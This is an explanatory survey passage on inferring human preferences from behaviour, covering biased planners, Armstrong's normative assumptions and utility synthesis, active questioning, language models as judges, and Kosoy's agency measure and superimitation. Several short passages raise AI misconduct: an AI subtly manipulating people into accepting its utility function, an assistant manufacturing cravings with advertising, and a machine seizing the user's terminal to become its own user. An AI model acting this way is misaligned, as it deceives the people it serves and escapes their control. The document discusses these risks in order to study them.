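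The table also suggests that much of the benefit came from not having to know in advance whether someone was noisy. For people without noise, learning their biases did hardly any better than using the same network and assuming they had none. Learning biases was more clearly successful for the noisy naive and sophisticated discounters, where learning from known rewards scored almost 99, compared with about 76 for both the Boltzmann assumption and the near-optimal method.

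Another test shows that choosing a method by its predictive accuracy can mean choosing the one that has learned less about what a person wants. When the researchers skipped the initial training on a perfect planner, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, with an average score of 2.6. But when they moved the maze walls and kept the rewards in place, this version predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the full method.

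These simulated people plan the same way in every maze. Real people may well have different habits for different tasks, so a decision model learned from someone's shopping might not apply to their choice of career. An observer who wants to learn from known rewards also has to find out what those rewards are from something other than behaviour.

### People who are still finding out what they like

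Someone new in town may try every bakery before settling on a favourite. Their early visits are poor evidence of their tastes, because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from such a person's visits without seeing how much they enjoy each one.

One of the paper's two models of the person limits their regret. Their regret after N visits is the total reward they would have received by always going to the best bakery, minus what they actually received. The paper calls the person a no-regret learner if this regret is at most f(N), where f(N) grows more slowly than N, so that the average regret per visit shrinks towards zero.

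The observer can then find the best bakery simply by guessing the one the person visited last. An assistant that follows this guess repeats the person's choices one visit late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most 1 + f(N). When the best action depends on the situation, the observer remembers the person's last action in each situation, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(N).

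The observer can't recover the rewards themselves, not even the best bakery's. Suppose there are two bakeries and the person always goes to the first. Both might be worth 0.5, or the first might be worth 1 and the second 0. The person has no regret in either case. The observer's safest guess, 0.75 and 0.25, is off by 0.25 for each bakery in both cases, and watching more visits won't improve it.

The paper's other model assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. They keep visiting every bakery now and then, so the frequencies contain information about all of them. If p(a) is the share of visits to bakery a, and the rewards add up to zero, the observer's estimate is

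R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all bakeries)

With β at 1 and shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − ε, no estimate is wrong by more than

(2/(κβ)) × √(2 ln(2nN/ε)/N) + f(N)/(κN)

Here n is the number of bakeries, and κ is the smallest probability of visiting any of them, among both the observed shares and the true Boltzmann probabilities. The function f(N) now limits the total error in the person's own estimates. The first term comes from the observer's limited data and the second from the person's early mistakes. If f(N) is √N, the whole bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

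The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of data. After 10,000 visits to the three bakeries, with κ at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, the bound is still about 1.2, while the estimates for the best and worst bakeries differ by only 1.8. The actual error may be much smaller, and the researchers leave open whether the bounds can be improved. If one bakery is rarely visited, κ is very small and the bound is worse.

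| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Learner who converges to Boltzmann rationality |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann choice probabilities | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The rewards | Proved impossible | Proved, if β is known |

The conjectures state that the observer can learn fast enough to keep the total divergence between the predicted and true choice probabilities from growing faster than β√(nN), or, with several situations, β√N times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions. This would also give a guarantee about the best action, though a weaker one already follows from the proved bound when there is only one situation. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the true best.

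When the person's actions affect what happens next, the same method recovers only how much better one action is than another in each situation, counting later rewards. Many reward functions produce the same differences, as potential shaping shows.

### Planning and habit in the brain

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, propose using neuroscience to look for a person's values in the process that produces their choices. They start from evidence that the brain has more than one way of valuing actions. A model-based system predicts where each action will lead and values the result. A model-free system repeats whatever has worked before. If a bakery switches to a worse doughnut recipe, a person's model-based system can steer them elsewhere as soon as they hear the news, while their model-free system keeps them going back until enough bad doughnuts have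 weakened the habit.

People's choices might then be inconsistent because the two systems value options differently, even if one of them contains a consistent utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the model-based system could contain such a function, and that researchers may be able to extract it directly. They expect people to reject the model-free system's valuations on reflection because that system is "blind" and "stupid" in comparison.

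The evidence for such a function was thin. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser acknowledges that nobody knew whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. He also adds a third system, which produces automatic reactions such as approaching food. Muehlhauser and Helm report that the brain usually encodes value relative to a reference point, which changes with what a person is looking at or believes they own. A utility function extracted at one moment might therefore not fit the next.

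Even a consistent model-based system might not contain everything a person values. Someone might phone their mother every Sunday out of habit, but find a reason to do something more useful whenever they think about it. An assistant that inferred their values only from deliberation would help them stop calling. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly worried that love and friendship might be in the systems the proposal discards. Muehlhauser and Helm's own review of the research describes human values as the product of both systems interacting.

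People also make mistakes when they deliberate. Alice is planning when she sets off past the doughnut shop, and so is the player who wastes a key. Removing habit from their choices would still leave Alice's biased discounting and the limit on how far ahead the player looks.

Later research has made the division between the model-based and model-free systems less clear. Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, describe the two systems as a successful framework for explaining behaviour and brain data. Researchers usually think the systems compete for control, but some have proposed that they cooperate. In an algorithm called Dyna, for example, the model-based system replays past experience to train the model-free one, and researchers have looked for something similar in people. Krueger and Griffiths propose another link, in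 which the model-based system supplies extra rewards for the model-free system to learn from.

If people's brains work in either of these ways, some habits are the stored results of earlier planning. A person who worked out years ago that walking home through the park makes them feel better may no longer remember why they do it. An assistant that dismissed the walk as mere habit would discard a conclusion the person reached by deliberation.

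## Adding assumptions and questions to observed behaviour

A habit based on a conclusion the person reached earlier can look exactly like one that serves no purpose. To tell them apart, an observer needs a normative assumption, which specifies what behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot derive one from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Researchers have tried to write some of them down and to fill the gaps by asking people questions.

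### Regret

Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" seems to be identifying their own mistake. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong works out what an observer gains by trusting such statements. In one example, a person has an equal chance of being given a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone.

Suppose the sword is worth α more to them than the iPhone. They may also care what they say. Saying "I'm happy" instead of "I'm unhappy" is worth β in general, plus γ if they got the sword or δ if they got the iPhone. Any of these numbers can be negative. If the person chooses their words perfectly, β + γ is at least zero and β + δ is at most zero. But their words put no limit on α, because they didn't choose the gift. They might prefer the iPhone and enjoy saying the opposite. If we also assume that expressions of regret are sincere,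 α must be at least zero.

The assumption doesn't show that the person is rational. Someone who always does the opposite of what they want would say the same things if they wanted the sword, wanted to lie about it, and failed. Armstrong addresses this by letting the person influence which gift arrives. If they repeatedly work towards the gift they later say they wanted, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. Simplicity alone couldn't settle this, but it helps once the observer trusts the person's regret.

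If the doughnut buyer wishes every morning that they had walked past the bakery, then under this assumption the purchase was a mistake. But people also express regret to be polite, or because a colleague is on a diet. One commenter imagines a person who regrets every choice, so their regrets would reveal nothing. Armstrong accepts that the reliability of regret depends on context in a complicated way. A complicated list of exceptions brings back much of the original difficulty. He also warns against relying on regret alone, because an assistant that did so might talk the buyer out of feeling any.

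### Calm choices

Many people would trust a calm choice over a rushed one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a theory that supports this, resource rationality, in which people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A hurried choice may be the best someone can manage and still miss what they want, so choices made after longer deliberation are better evidence of their preferences. For the doughnut buyer, this suggests giving more weight to the orders placed a day ahead than to the evening purchases.

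But calm people make mistakes too. A random number can sway what they will pay even in a quiet classroom. That looks more like a mistake than paying less to a rude seller, as in the chocolate shop, even though the classroom is calmer. A second essay titled *Normative assumptions* adds a case in which the organisers of an experiment broadcast the seller's insults and the buyers' decisions to the whole world. Armstrong considers it perfectly rational to let the insults affect the price in that case.

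Armstrong's explanation is that people understand themselves through stories in which a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, account for many choices. Public humiliation fits easily into such a story, but people dismiss a sensitivity to random numbers as a quirk because it doesn't fit. A commenter adds that someone who greatly enjoyed being influenced by random numbers might be willing to pay for the experience, in which case the higher price wouldn't be a mistake.

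### Shared judgements

*Humans interpreting humans* proposes the broader assumption that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about both. Most people agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. The people they describe would usually agree too. Armstrong attributes this agreement to evolution, which gave people similar mental machinery and led them to use it to interpret both themselves and others.

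The psychologists Jern, Lucas and Kemp propose that people learn each other's preferences by working backwards through a model of how people decide, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. In one of their experiments, participants ranked 47 choices according to how strongly each suggested a preference.

The assumption works only to the extent that the person resembles the people judging them. In the doughnut case, friends who all disapprove of sugar might agree that the buyer is weak-willed even if the buyer just likes doughnuts. Armstrong notes that researchers already rely on the assumption without saying so when they adjust a formal model until the simulated person behaves like a human. He sees nothing wrong with this, provided they recognise that they are projecting their own judgements.

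### Armstrong's procedure for building a utility function

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda aims to combine one person's preferences, at roughly one moment, into a utility function. He says in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), that he is aiming for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. He wants a utility function mainly for stability, because without one a person's preferences can drift depending on the order in which they encounter their options.

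The procedure starts from small comparisons in a person's mental models. For example, someone going to the cinema might prefer to bring a friend. Their model of the evening contains the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else. *Partial preferences and models* calls such a comparison a partial preference because it holds the rest of the world constant. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures its strength.

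Treating these comparisons as the person's real preferences is a normative assumption. It avoids the impossibility theorem because it uses what happens inside the brain, not just behaviour. Researchers would then have to find out what patterns of brain activity represent, and Armstrong suggests testing this by checking what the patterns predict. If a pattern supposedly represents hunger but predicts sex instead of eating, the label is wrong.

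A hypothetical question can also bring a partial preference to mind. Armstrong wants such questions to be short, since a long description could sway the answer. In *simple and composite partial preferences*, he asks himself whether a valuable cathedral relic would be worth a human life. Answering takes a chain of reasoning, including the thought that visitors would still enjoy the cathedral without the relic, so he breaks his answer down into several simple preferences.

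Machine learning would group answers to similar questions and extend them to new situations. One commenter valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and said the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what the person's concepts refer to.

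By default, the procedure takes a weighted sum of preferences about the world. It combines preferences about one's own identity using a smoothed version of the minimum, which gives them more protection. Suppose the doughnut buyer wants to be both easy-going and disciplined. One way of life scores 10 and 0 on these, and another scores 4 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first, by 10 to 8, while taking the minimum favours the second, by 4 to 0.

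People also have preferences about their preferences, called meta-preferences, which raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Some apply to the procedure itself, such as a wish to give less weight to preferences that vary from one answer to the next.

Suppose the doughnut buyer's answers give a weight of 5 to having a warm doughnut tonight and 4 to having a clear head tomorrow. The buyer also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, against letting the smell of a bakery determine what they eat. Their answers about the doughnut vary with the time of day and have a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for their answers about tomorrow.

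| Stage | Doughnut tonight | Clear head tomorrow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the answers | 5 | 4 | Buy the doughnut |
| After the meta-preference about the smell | 3 | 4 | Walk past |
| After subtracting the standard deviations | 1.5 | 3.5 | Walk past |

Armstrong gives a similar example in the interview, with a piece of cake and a wish to be thin. His procedure does not automatically favour the long-term preference, but he expects people's meta-preferences to shift the balance towards it. The outcome depends on the weights, so if the meta-preference about the smell had a weight of only 0.5, the doughnut would still win at the second stage, by 4.5 to 4.

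*Learning (meta-)preferences*, an earlier proposal of his, had no such balance. It counted something as a bias only if the person endorsed that description at some level, and higher-level preferences always overruled lower ones. For example, a polite guest takes the second-largest slice of cake, so the choice depends on the other slices. Many people would agree that options they don't choose shouldn't affect their decision. If the guest agrees, that principle overrules the choice under the earlier proposal, unless a still higher preference excuses it. Under the later procedure, a vague wish for consistency can also lose to a strong lower-level preference.

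*Full toy model for preference learning* tests the procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes arriving on a conveyor belt. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and one anywhere else. To compare positions on the belt with positions elsewhere, the procedure gives both groups the same average value. Some places on the belt then have a positive value, which makes no sense. The robot's meta-preference that only the sorting bins should matter happens to remove the problem. For a person without that meta-preference, the odd values would remain.

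People may also reject the result just because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggests involving them in building it. He also says that if the utility function were safe enough, an AI might subtly manipulate people towards accepting it. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would want to rebel and would trust the AI less, and asked why they shouldn't be free to change the function instead.

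### Can the AI correct the procedure?

Armstrong argues that even a rough version of the procedure would avoid terrible outcomes. Suppose an AI learned that people dislike pain, and it considered ending all close relationships because they can be painful. People can easily see that almost nobody wants total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI could see it too.

A commenter objected that this argument relies on the AI's intelligence, even though, as the commenter understood the agenda, a separate algorithm infers the preferences and gives the AI the finished utility function. The AI's intelligence would then be no reason to think that the algorithm had worked well.

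Armstrong replied that he had been describing the value of approximating an ideal. The AI would receive a definition of the utility function, an account of what its concepts refer to, and acceptable ways of approximating the result. It would use its intelligence to help carry out the definition. Asked how anyone could be confident that the definition captures what people care about, he pointed to the rest of the agenda and said more research was needed.

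The reply deals only with errors of calculation. If the definition leaves out something important, a more intelligent AI will follow the faulty definition more accurately. Suppose the definition counts only preferences that people can describe in a sentence, and the doughnut buyer can't explain what they enjoy about chatting to the baker. The AI might understand that the chats matter to them, but the definition wouldn't require it to act on that knowledge.

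### Why answers need a decision model

Questions can cover situations that haven't happened yet. An assistant can ask the doughnut buyer about a bakery that bakes smaller doughnuts, or ask which of two preferences is stronger. But an answer is also behaviour, and people lie, forget things and try to please whoever is asking. A commenter on the toy model notes that people struggle to use a rating scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not notice the problem.

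Training a machine to detect unreliable answers doesn't avoid this problem, because someone has to label the examples. According to the second essay on normative assumptions, those labels are just more human answers. Armstrong would first teach the machine to recognise the emotions and stories that people consider important, and only then let it ask questions. He suspects this would be more stable than letting the machine find its own categories.

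Answers and actions can also differ in systematic ways. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to language models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. In every game, the models kept more for themselves than their answers implied, so an observer who relied on those answers would have overestimated their generosity. The size of the gap may not apply to people.

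In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared people's descriptions of their preferences with their choices in a study of 267 American adults. Each person chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the choices or the instructions to predict what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

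| What the AI received | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Just two well-selected choices were as useful as the written instructions. The AI-written instructions did almost as well as the choices, which suggests that people's difficulty was in putting their preferences into words. When participants could pick which kind of information the AI would use, those for whom one kind worked better picked it 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing.

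The advantage of choices was greatest for people who often chose inconsistently, as in Allais's problem. But the experiment counts a prediction as correct whenever it matches what the person did, even if the person made a mistake. By this measure, an AI given the doughnut buyer's receipts does better than one given the statement "I want to eat well", because it correctly predicts tonight's doughnut. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that evaluation is harder when people are biased towards the present, because it may be unclear what they truly prefer.

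### Choosing the next question

Active preference learning selects questions that should reduce the observer's uncertainty the most. If w stands for the unknown preferences and H measures uncertainty in bits, the expected gain from a question is

H(w) − the average of H(w) after each possible answer

Suppose an assistant thinks a doughnut is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than fruit to a person. It learns nothing by asking "doughnut or nothing?" if the person would give the same answer in both cases. It would gain 1 bit of information by asking "doughnut or fruit?" if the person never made mistakes, but only 0.16 bits if the person followed the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1, because 27% of the answers would then be wrong.

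*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this method to robots. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping it away from a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. The robot uses an existing technique to detect which features the person neglected. It keeps what it learned about the other features and starts over on the neglected ones, so its questions focus on them. It can also tell the person which feature to consider.

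The model of the answers gives each feature its own β. If the robot asks someone to consider only the distance to people, it sets β to zero for every other feature, so it doesn't treat the answer as evidence about the laptop.

In simulations covering 20 combinations of tasks and neglected features, the robot's behaviour scored 13.0% higher than with standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. Explanations sometimes helped the robot at first but later limited its improvement, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the rest.

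The researchers also tested 12 people under all four combinations of old or new starting beliefs, with or without explanations. Participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each combination. The new beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the robot's results, and they worked better together. Participants found the questions easier with explanations but didn't significantly prefer having them. Some wanted to balance the features themselves. The researchers had told everyone what goals to pursue and given the robot a correct list of the neglected features. The study therefore shows that good questions can recover goals people have been given, which is easier than finding out what they want.

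Language models can also choose the questions. Merker and colleagues cite MAPLE (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025), which uses a language model to select questions and make them easier to answer. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a language model to ask clarifying questions and summarise what it learns, with a penalty for ineffective questions. It outperformed earlier methods on standard tests, but language models simulated the users, in conversations generated by GPT-4. The paper acknowledges that real people may respond differently. The doughnut buyer may not have worked out what they want, whereas a simulated user can usually state a preference when asked.

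### Can language models supply the missing assumptions?

Merker and colleagues also use a language model to judge which features are irrelevant. When the robot carries coffee past an apple, it can assume that the distance to the apple doesn't matter. This is a small normative assumption that nobody had to write by hand.

In 2019 Armstrong expected this to be much harder. He argued in *Ultra-simplified research agenda* that people understand each other's minds instinctively but can't easily explain how, so developers would have to build this ability into an AI deliberately. A commenter replied that the same argument applies to recognising cats, where general learning methods beat hand-written rules. Armstrong accepted that such methods might work if trained on the right data, but said they wouldn't resolve cases where people's preferences are undefined.

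Language models learn from text that contains people's judgements about mistakes, expressed as blame, excuses and regret. A developer who trusts those judgements is making a normative assumption, so learning from them doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. The developer also has to decide whose judgements to trust when people disagree.

A model that learns from people might also copy their inconsistencies. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) builds on research in which people condemned someone for making accurate statistical judgements about gender and professions. In its experiment, two language models used background statistics to update their own beliefs. Later in the same session, they read about a person who had reasoned in a similar way, and rated that person unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent.

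The models' judgements agreed with people's but conflicted with the models' own reasoning. Some of the conflict may be defensible, since a judgement can be accurate but unfair to the individual. That doesn't explain why the models called the person inaccurate. An assistant that relied on these ratings to identify mistakes would try to correct sound reasoning.

Models may also differ from people in how they make decisions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) finds that they perform well on psychological decision tasks but don't reason as people do. This is a reason for caution, though a model can recognise a weakness it doesn't share, just as a strong chess player can see why a beginner blundered. But a model focused on outcomes might mistake a customer's loyalty to a mediocre bakery for an error.

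If a language model matched people's judgements across many cases, it could probably rule out absurd conclusions, such as that people avoid heroin by mistake. This would improve on methods that treat every reward function as possible. But agreement with most people wouldn't show that the model was right about a particular doughnut buyer, or that people's judgements were themselves right. A harder test would be whether the model can predict which judgement people settle on when they change their minds after thinking a case over.

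## Definitions of a utility function that apply to any agent

All the methods so far depend on prior knowledge about people, such as which biases they have or when their regret is sincere. A more ambitious approach is to find a definition that takes any policy or program, human or not, and returns the utility function it pursues, without using a list of human errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every policy, so the definition would still need a normative assumption, but one general assumption might be enough.

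### The simplest utility function that fits

*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* begins with a naive definition, in which the observer looks for the simplest utility function that would make an ideal optimiser behave as the person does. One such optimiser is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, treats environments with shorter programs as more likely, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

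If we model a person as an ideal optimiser, which makes no mistakes, the utility function has to account for the person's mistakes as well as their values. The doughnut buyer buys tonight's doughnut and refuses tomorrow's. An ideal optimiser would do both only if it valued a doughnut bought on the spot more than the same doughnut ordered ahead, so the inferred function would include that preference. For the students who bid on chocolates, it would include a preference for prices close to their social security numbers. A machine that maximised such a function would repeat these errors more skilfully than the person did.

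The article suggests building every known bias into the optimiser, so that the utility function no longer has to explain them. But any bias researchers overlook would stay in the utility function, perhaps permanently. To discover the biases, researchers could watch people perform tasks with known goals, much as Shah and colleagues did with simulated people. The article warns that a complete model might need as much data as a human brain contains, which it estimates at tens of petabytes. It finds no practical way to learn people's errors from ordinary behaviour, where their goals are unknown.

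### Keeping several utility functions in play

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that assigns a probability to each candidate utility function based on everything it has observed. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility averaged over all the candidates.

Suppose such an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a delivery of doughnuts is worth 1 to the buyer and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. The delivery is worth −0.2 on average, so the agent doesn't order it. If the agent could find out which function is right before deciding, it would order only in the first case and expect to gain 0.6. It would therefore be willing to ask, as long as asking reduced utility by less than 0.6.

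Dewey's design specifies how an agent should act on uncertain conclusions about someone's values, but it leaves open which utility functions should be candidates and how each observation should change their probabilities. To learn anything from a purchase, the agent would still need a model of how the buyer makes decisions.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way to choose among utility functions. In her approach, a goal explains an agent's behaviour well if the goal is simple to describe but the agent pursues it so effectively that no simple policy would do as well. She scores a policy π as follows:

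g₀(π) = sup over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π according to U. K is Kolmogorov complexity. The expected utilities use a prior that favours simple environments, like the one in AIXI.

The first term, min K(π′), is the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent. It is large when matching the agent takes a lot of skill. The second term, K(U), penalises complicated goals. The supremum is the highest score that any utility function reaches or approaches. The functions that score at or near it are the candidates for what the agent wants.

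Suppose the doughnut buyer moves to a city with hundreds of bakeries and becomes very good at finding fresh doughnuts, regardless of queues and opening hours. The shortest program for the buyer's whole policy is 1,000 bits long. The table scores five possible goals, using invented program lengths. The last four correspond to Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate decompositions and the reversed one.

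| What the utility function rewards | Length of the function (bits) | Simplest policy that does at least as well (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh doughnuts | 50 | 700 | 650 |
| Everything equally (indifferent) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Whatever the buyer does (greedy) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Anything except what the buyer does (anti-greedy) | 1,000 | 10 | −990 |
| Avoiding fresh doughnuts (reversed) | 50 | 10 | −40 |

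In the first row, the simplest adequate policy is shorter than the buyer's own because it leaves out habits that don't help the buyer find doughnuts, such as always crossing the road at the same corner.

The greedy function, which rewards exactly what the agent does, scores about zero for any agent. The first term is at most K(π), because the agent's own policy always does at least as well as itself. But the function has to describe the agent's behaviour, so its length is also about K(π), which cancels the first term.

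The other degenerate goals fail because they make the buyer look unskilled. Under the indifferent function, every policy is equally good, even staying at home. Under the anti-greedy function, the buyer earns the lowest possible utility, so any policy does at least as well. Under the reversed function, staying at home is better than a skilled search for doughnuts.

### The assumption that agents are maximisers

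Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simple explanations could not exclude these decompositions. Kosoy's measure can, because it restricts which decision models are allowed. It assumes that the agent is trying to maximise something, perhaps imperfectly, and that the agent wants what it is skilled at achieving. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. For Rubinstein and Salant's hypothetical chooser, who acts to minimise their own happiness, the measure would identify unhappiness as the goal.

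The assumption can also fail for ordinary people. Suppose the buyer values fruit more than doughnuts, but on most evenings gives in to the smell of baking and then searches very skilfully for a fresh doughnut. If a 30-bit policy of walking to the greengrocer gets more fruit than the buyer does, and the function that rewards fruit is 50 bits long, fruit scores −20. Doughnuts still score 650 because the buyer pursues them skilfully, so using the measure would lead us to count a temptation as a value.

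It handles clumsy errors better. If the buyer sometimes misreads the opening hours and arrives at a closed bakery, a desire for fresh doughnuts can still be the best explanation, with a somewhat lower score. Under the naive method, the inferred utility function would have to place some value on visiting closed bakeries.

### The problem of slow programs

The table's figure of 700 bits is too high. A program could find fresh doughnuts by brute force, simulating possible worlds and trying every plan in each. It would need only a description of the goal (50 bits), a general search procedure (say 300 bits) and a few more bits to specify an enormous time limit. If this program does as well as the buyer, the score for fresh doughnuts falls from 650 to just over 300.

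The same reasoning applies to other goals, so an agent with limited computing power could hardly ever score much more than the length of a general search procedure, however skilled it was. A commenter raised this objection, and Kosoy agreed it was important. She expects the version with unlimited computing power to serve only as a toy model, and wants to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. Finding a suitable measure is an open problem in her research programme.

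### Whether the answer is unique

Like any measure based on program length, the score depends on the programming language. Kosoy says there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, but she hopes that the choice of language matters less for agents with high scores.

With the full measure, g, Kosoy searches for the agent's prior as well as its utility function, but different combinations of the two can describe the same decision problem, just as the trip to the bakery fitted several combinations of belief and value. Kosoy suggests that the realistic aim is to recover the product of probability and utility.

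With the prior fixed, she considered the extreme case of an agent that is perfectly optimal for some utility function. She conjectured that if one policy is optimal for two utility functions, the functions must be locally equivalent, meaning that in a neighbourhood of any possible history, one equals α times the other plus β. Here α is positive, and both α and β may vary between neighbourhoods. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique in a similar sense.

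The conjecture is false as stated. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal policy never starts with a bus ride. If we set the utility of every history that starts with a bus ride to 0, the bus becomes no more attractive, so the same policy remains optimal. But the new function contains no information about what the agent would have enjoyed on the bus. Kosoy accepted this counterexample and suggested ways to repair the conjecture. The missing information could matter to an assistant, which might help most by arranging something the person has never chosen.

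Another commenter found a counterexample with two functions that both reward a long unbroken run of the same observation, but at different rates. For example, a run of n could be worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ under one and 1 − 1/3ⁿ under the other. If always taking the same action gives the best chance of a long run, that policy can be optimal for both functions, yet no single α and β can convert one function into the other for all long runs. The policy is too simple to count as highly agentic. The commenter suspects that similar examples exist for more complex policies but has not found one. Kosoy notes that other versions of the conjecture might still be true.

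### Doing better than the person

Kosoy wants to use the inferred utility function for what she calls superimitation, in which a machine pursues the same goals as a person but achieves them significantly better. Most inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match the person or to remove the noise from their choices.

She acknowledges that the utility function can presumably be inferred almost perfectly only as the agent's score approaches infinity, but an agent with an infinite score is already optimal and needs no help. For any other agent, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the gains from maximising it better. Suppose the doughnut buyer achieves 80% of the value possible under their true utility function. An assistant that perfectly maximises a slightly wrong function might choose a plan that achieves only 75%, leaving the buyer worse off than without help.

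Kosoy therefore wants to give the machine some other advantage. It could have more information, such as a view into every bakery's oven, or more possible actions. She finds this disappointing on its own because she also wants the machine to think better. A faster computer would let it work out plans that the person could not. Either advantage increases the possible gains, but neither corrects errors in the inferred function. A more powerful search might even find more plans that exploit those errors, just as reinforcement learning exploits the errors of a reward model.

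### Finding the user

To help someone, the machine must also know whose values to infer. Kosoy's proposal for this was first called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). She developed it into Physicalist Superimitation and later renamed that Computational Superimitation. In outline, the machine would:

1. Work out which programs the universe is running.
2. Use the agency measure to find out which of them are agents.
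3. Identify the user among those agents.
4. Infer the user's utility function from the user's program as it was before the machine began to influence them.
5. Act to maximise that function.

The first step comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), in which a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output would have meant different physical events. If the buyer's decision procedure had returned "walk past" instead of "buy", a doughnut would still be in the shop, so the universe is running that procedure.

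AIXI, by contrast, describes the world only through its own observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Kosoy describes someone throwing a towel over such an agent's camera. The agent takes seriously the hypothesis that "physics changes when all the pixels go black", because it is simple when stated in terms of the camera's images, though a physicist would find it absurd. Such an agent also can't make sense of events before it existed, but the fourth step requires it to study the user's past.

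In PreDCA, the machine looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. It rejects any hypothesis that includes precursors that are clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation that a hostile intelligence designed to mislead the machine. Otherwise it combines the utility functions of its human precursors. The later version looks for one particular user. The machine might start up in a room with someone who can see everything it outputs and whose behaviour it can observe closely. No other agent would have such a direct two-way connection with it at the start.

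Inferring the utility function from the user's past removes one incentive for manipulation. An assistant gains nothing by making the user crave doughnuts with an advertisement if the utility function comes from the time before the advertisement. The assistant could also use more than the user's actual behaviour, because the user's program determines what they would have done in any situation.

The method may also use the user's thoughts as evidence. Kosoy suspects that a later version of the measure would treat some of a person's thoughts as exchanges with an internal computer, and so as part of their policy. This could help with cases like Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, whose actions alone could not reveal her motives.

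### Gaps and criticism

Kosoy calls the proposal informal, and several of its parts are unfinished. She has no concrete plan for distinguishing humans from other kinds of agent, because that requires knowledge from outside computer science. The definition of a precursor can fail when a certain person definitely creates the machine under a hypothesis, because supposing that they don't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the machine's creation uncertain.

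The underlying theory also restricts what an agent can value. Kosoy told Filan that the theory's agents care only about which computations are running and what they output, so they value a thing and a simulation of it equally. The doughnut buyer, however, might prefer a real doughnut to a simulated one. Kosoy accepts that some people will object to this restriction, but says that others may find it liberating not to have to decide what makes something real.

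Another restriction, the monotonicity principle, meant that an agent could never prefer that a computation not run, so it couldn't treat a life of suffering as worse than no life. Kosoy called this constraint bizarre, but has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* expresses doubt that anyone can specify the intended relationship between a machine and its user precisely enough. If the user is defined as whoever controls a certain terminal, for example, the machine could seize the terminal and become its own user. Kosoy's version partly avoids this by identifying the user from the machine's earliest interactions. The article also raises the question of what counts as an agent, since people don't perfectly match any simple mathematical object. It says very few people understand the assumptions of superimitation well enough to question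 them, and expresses hope that Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel won't build a superintelligence based on it without wider agreement.

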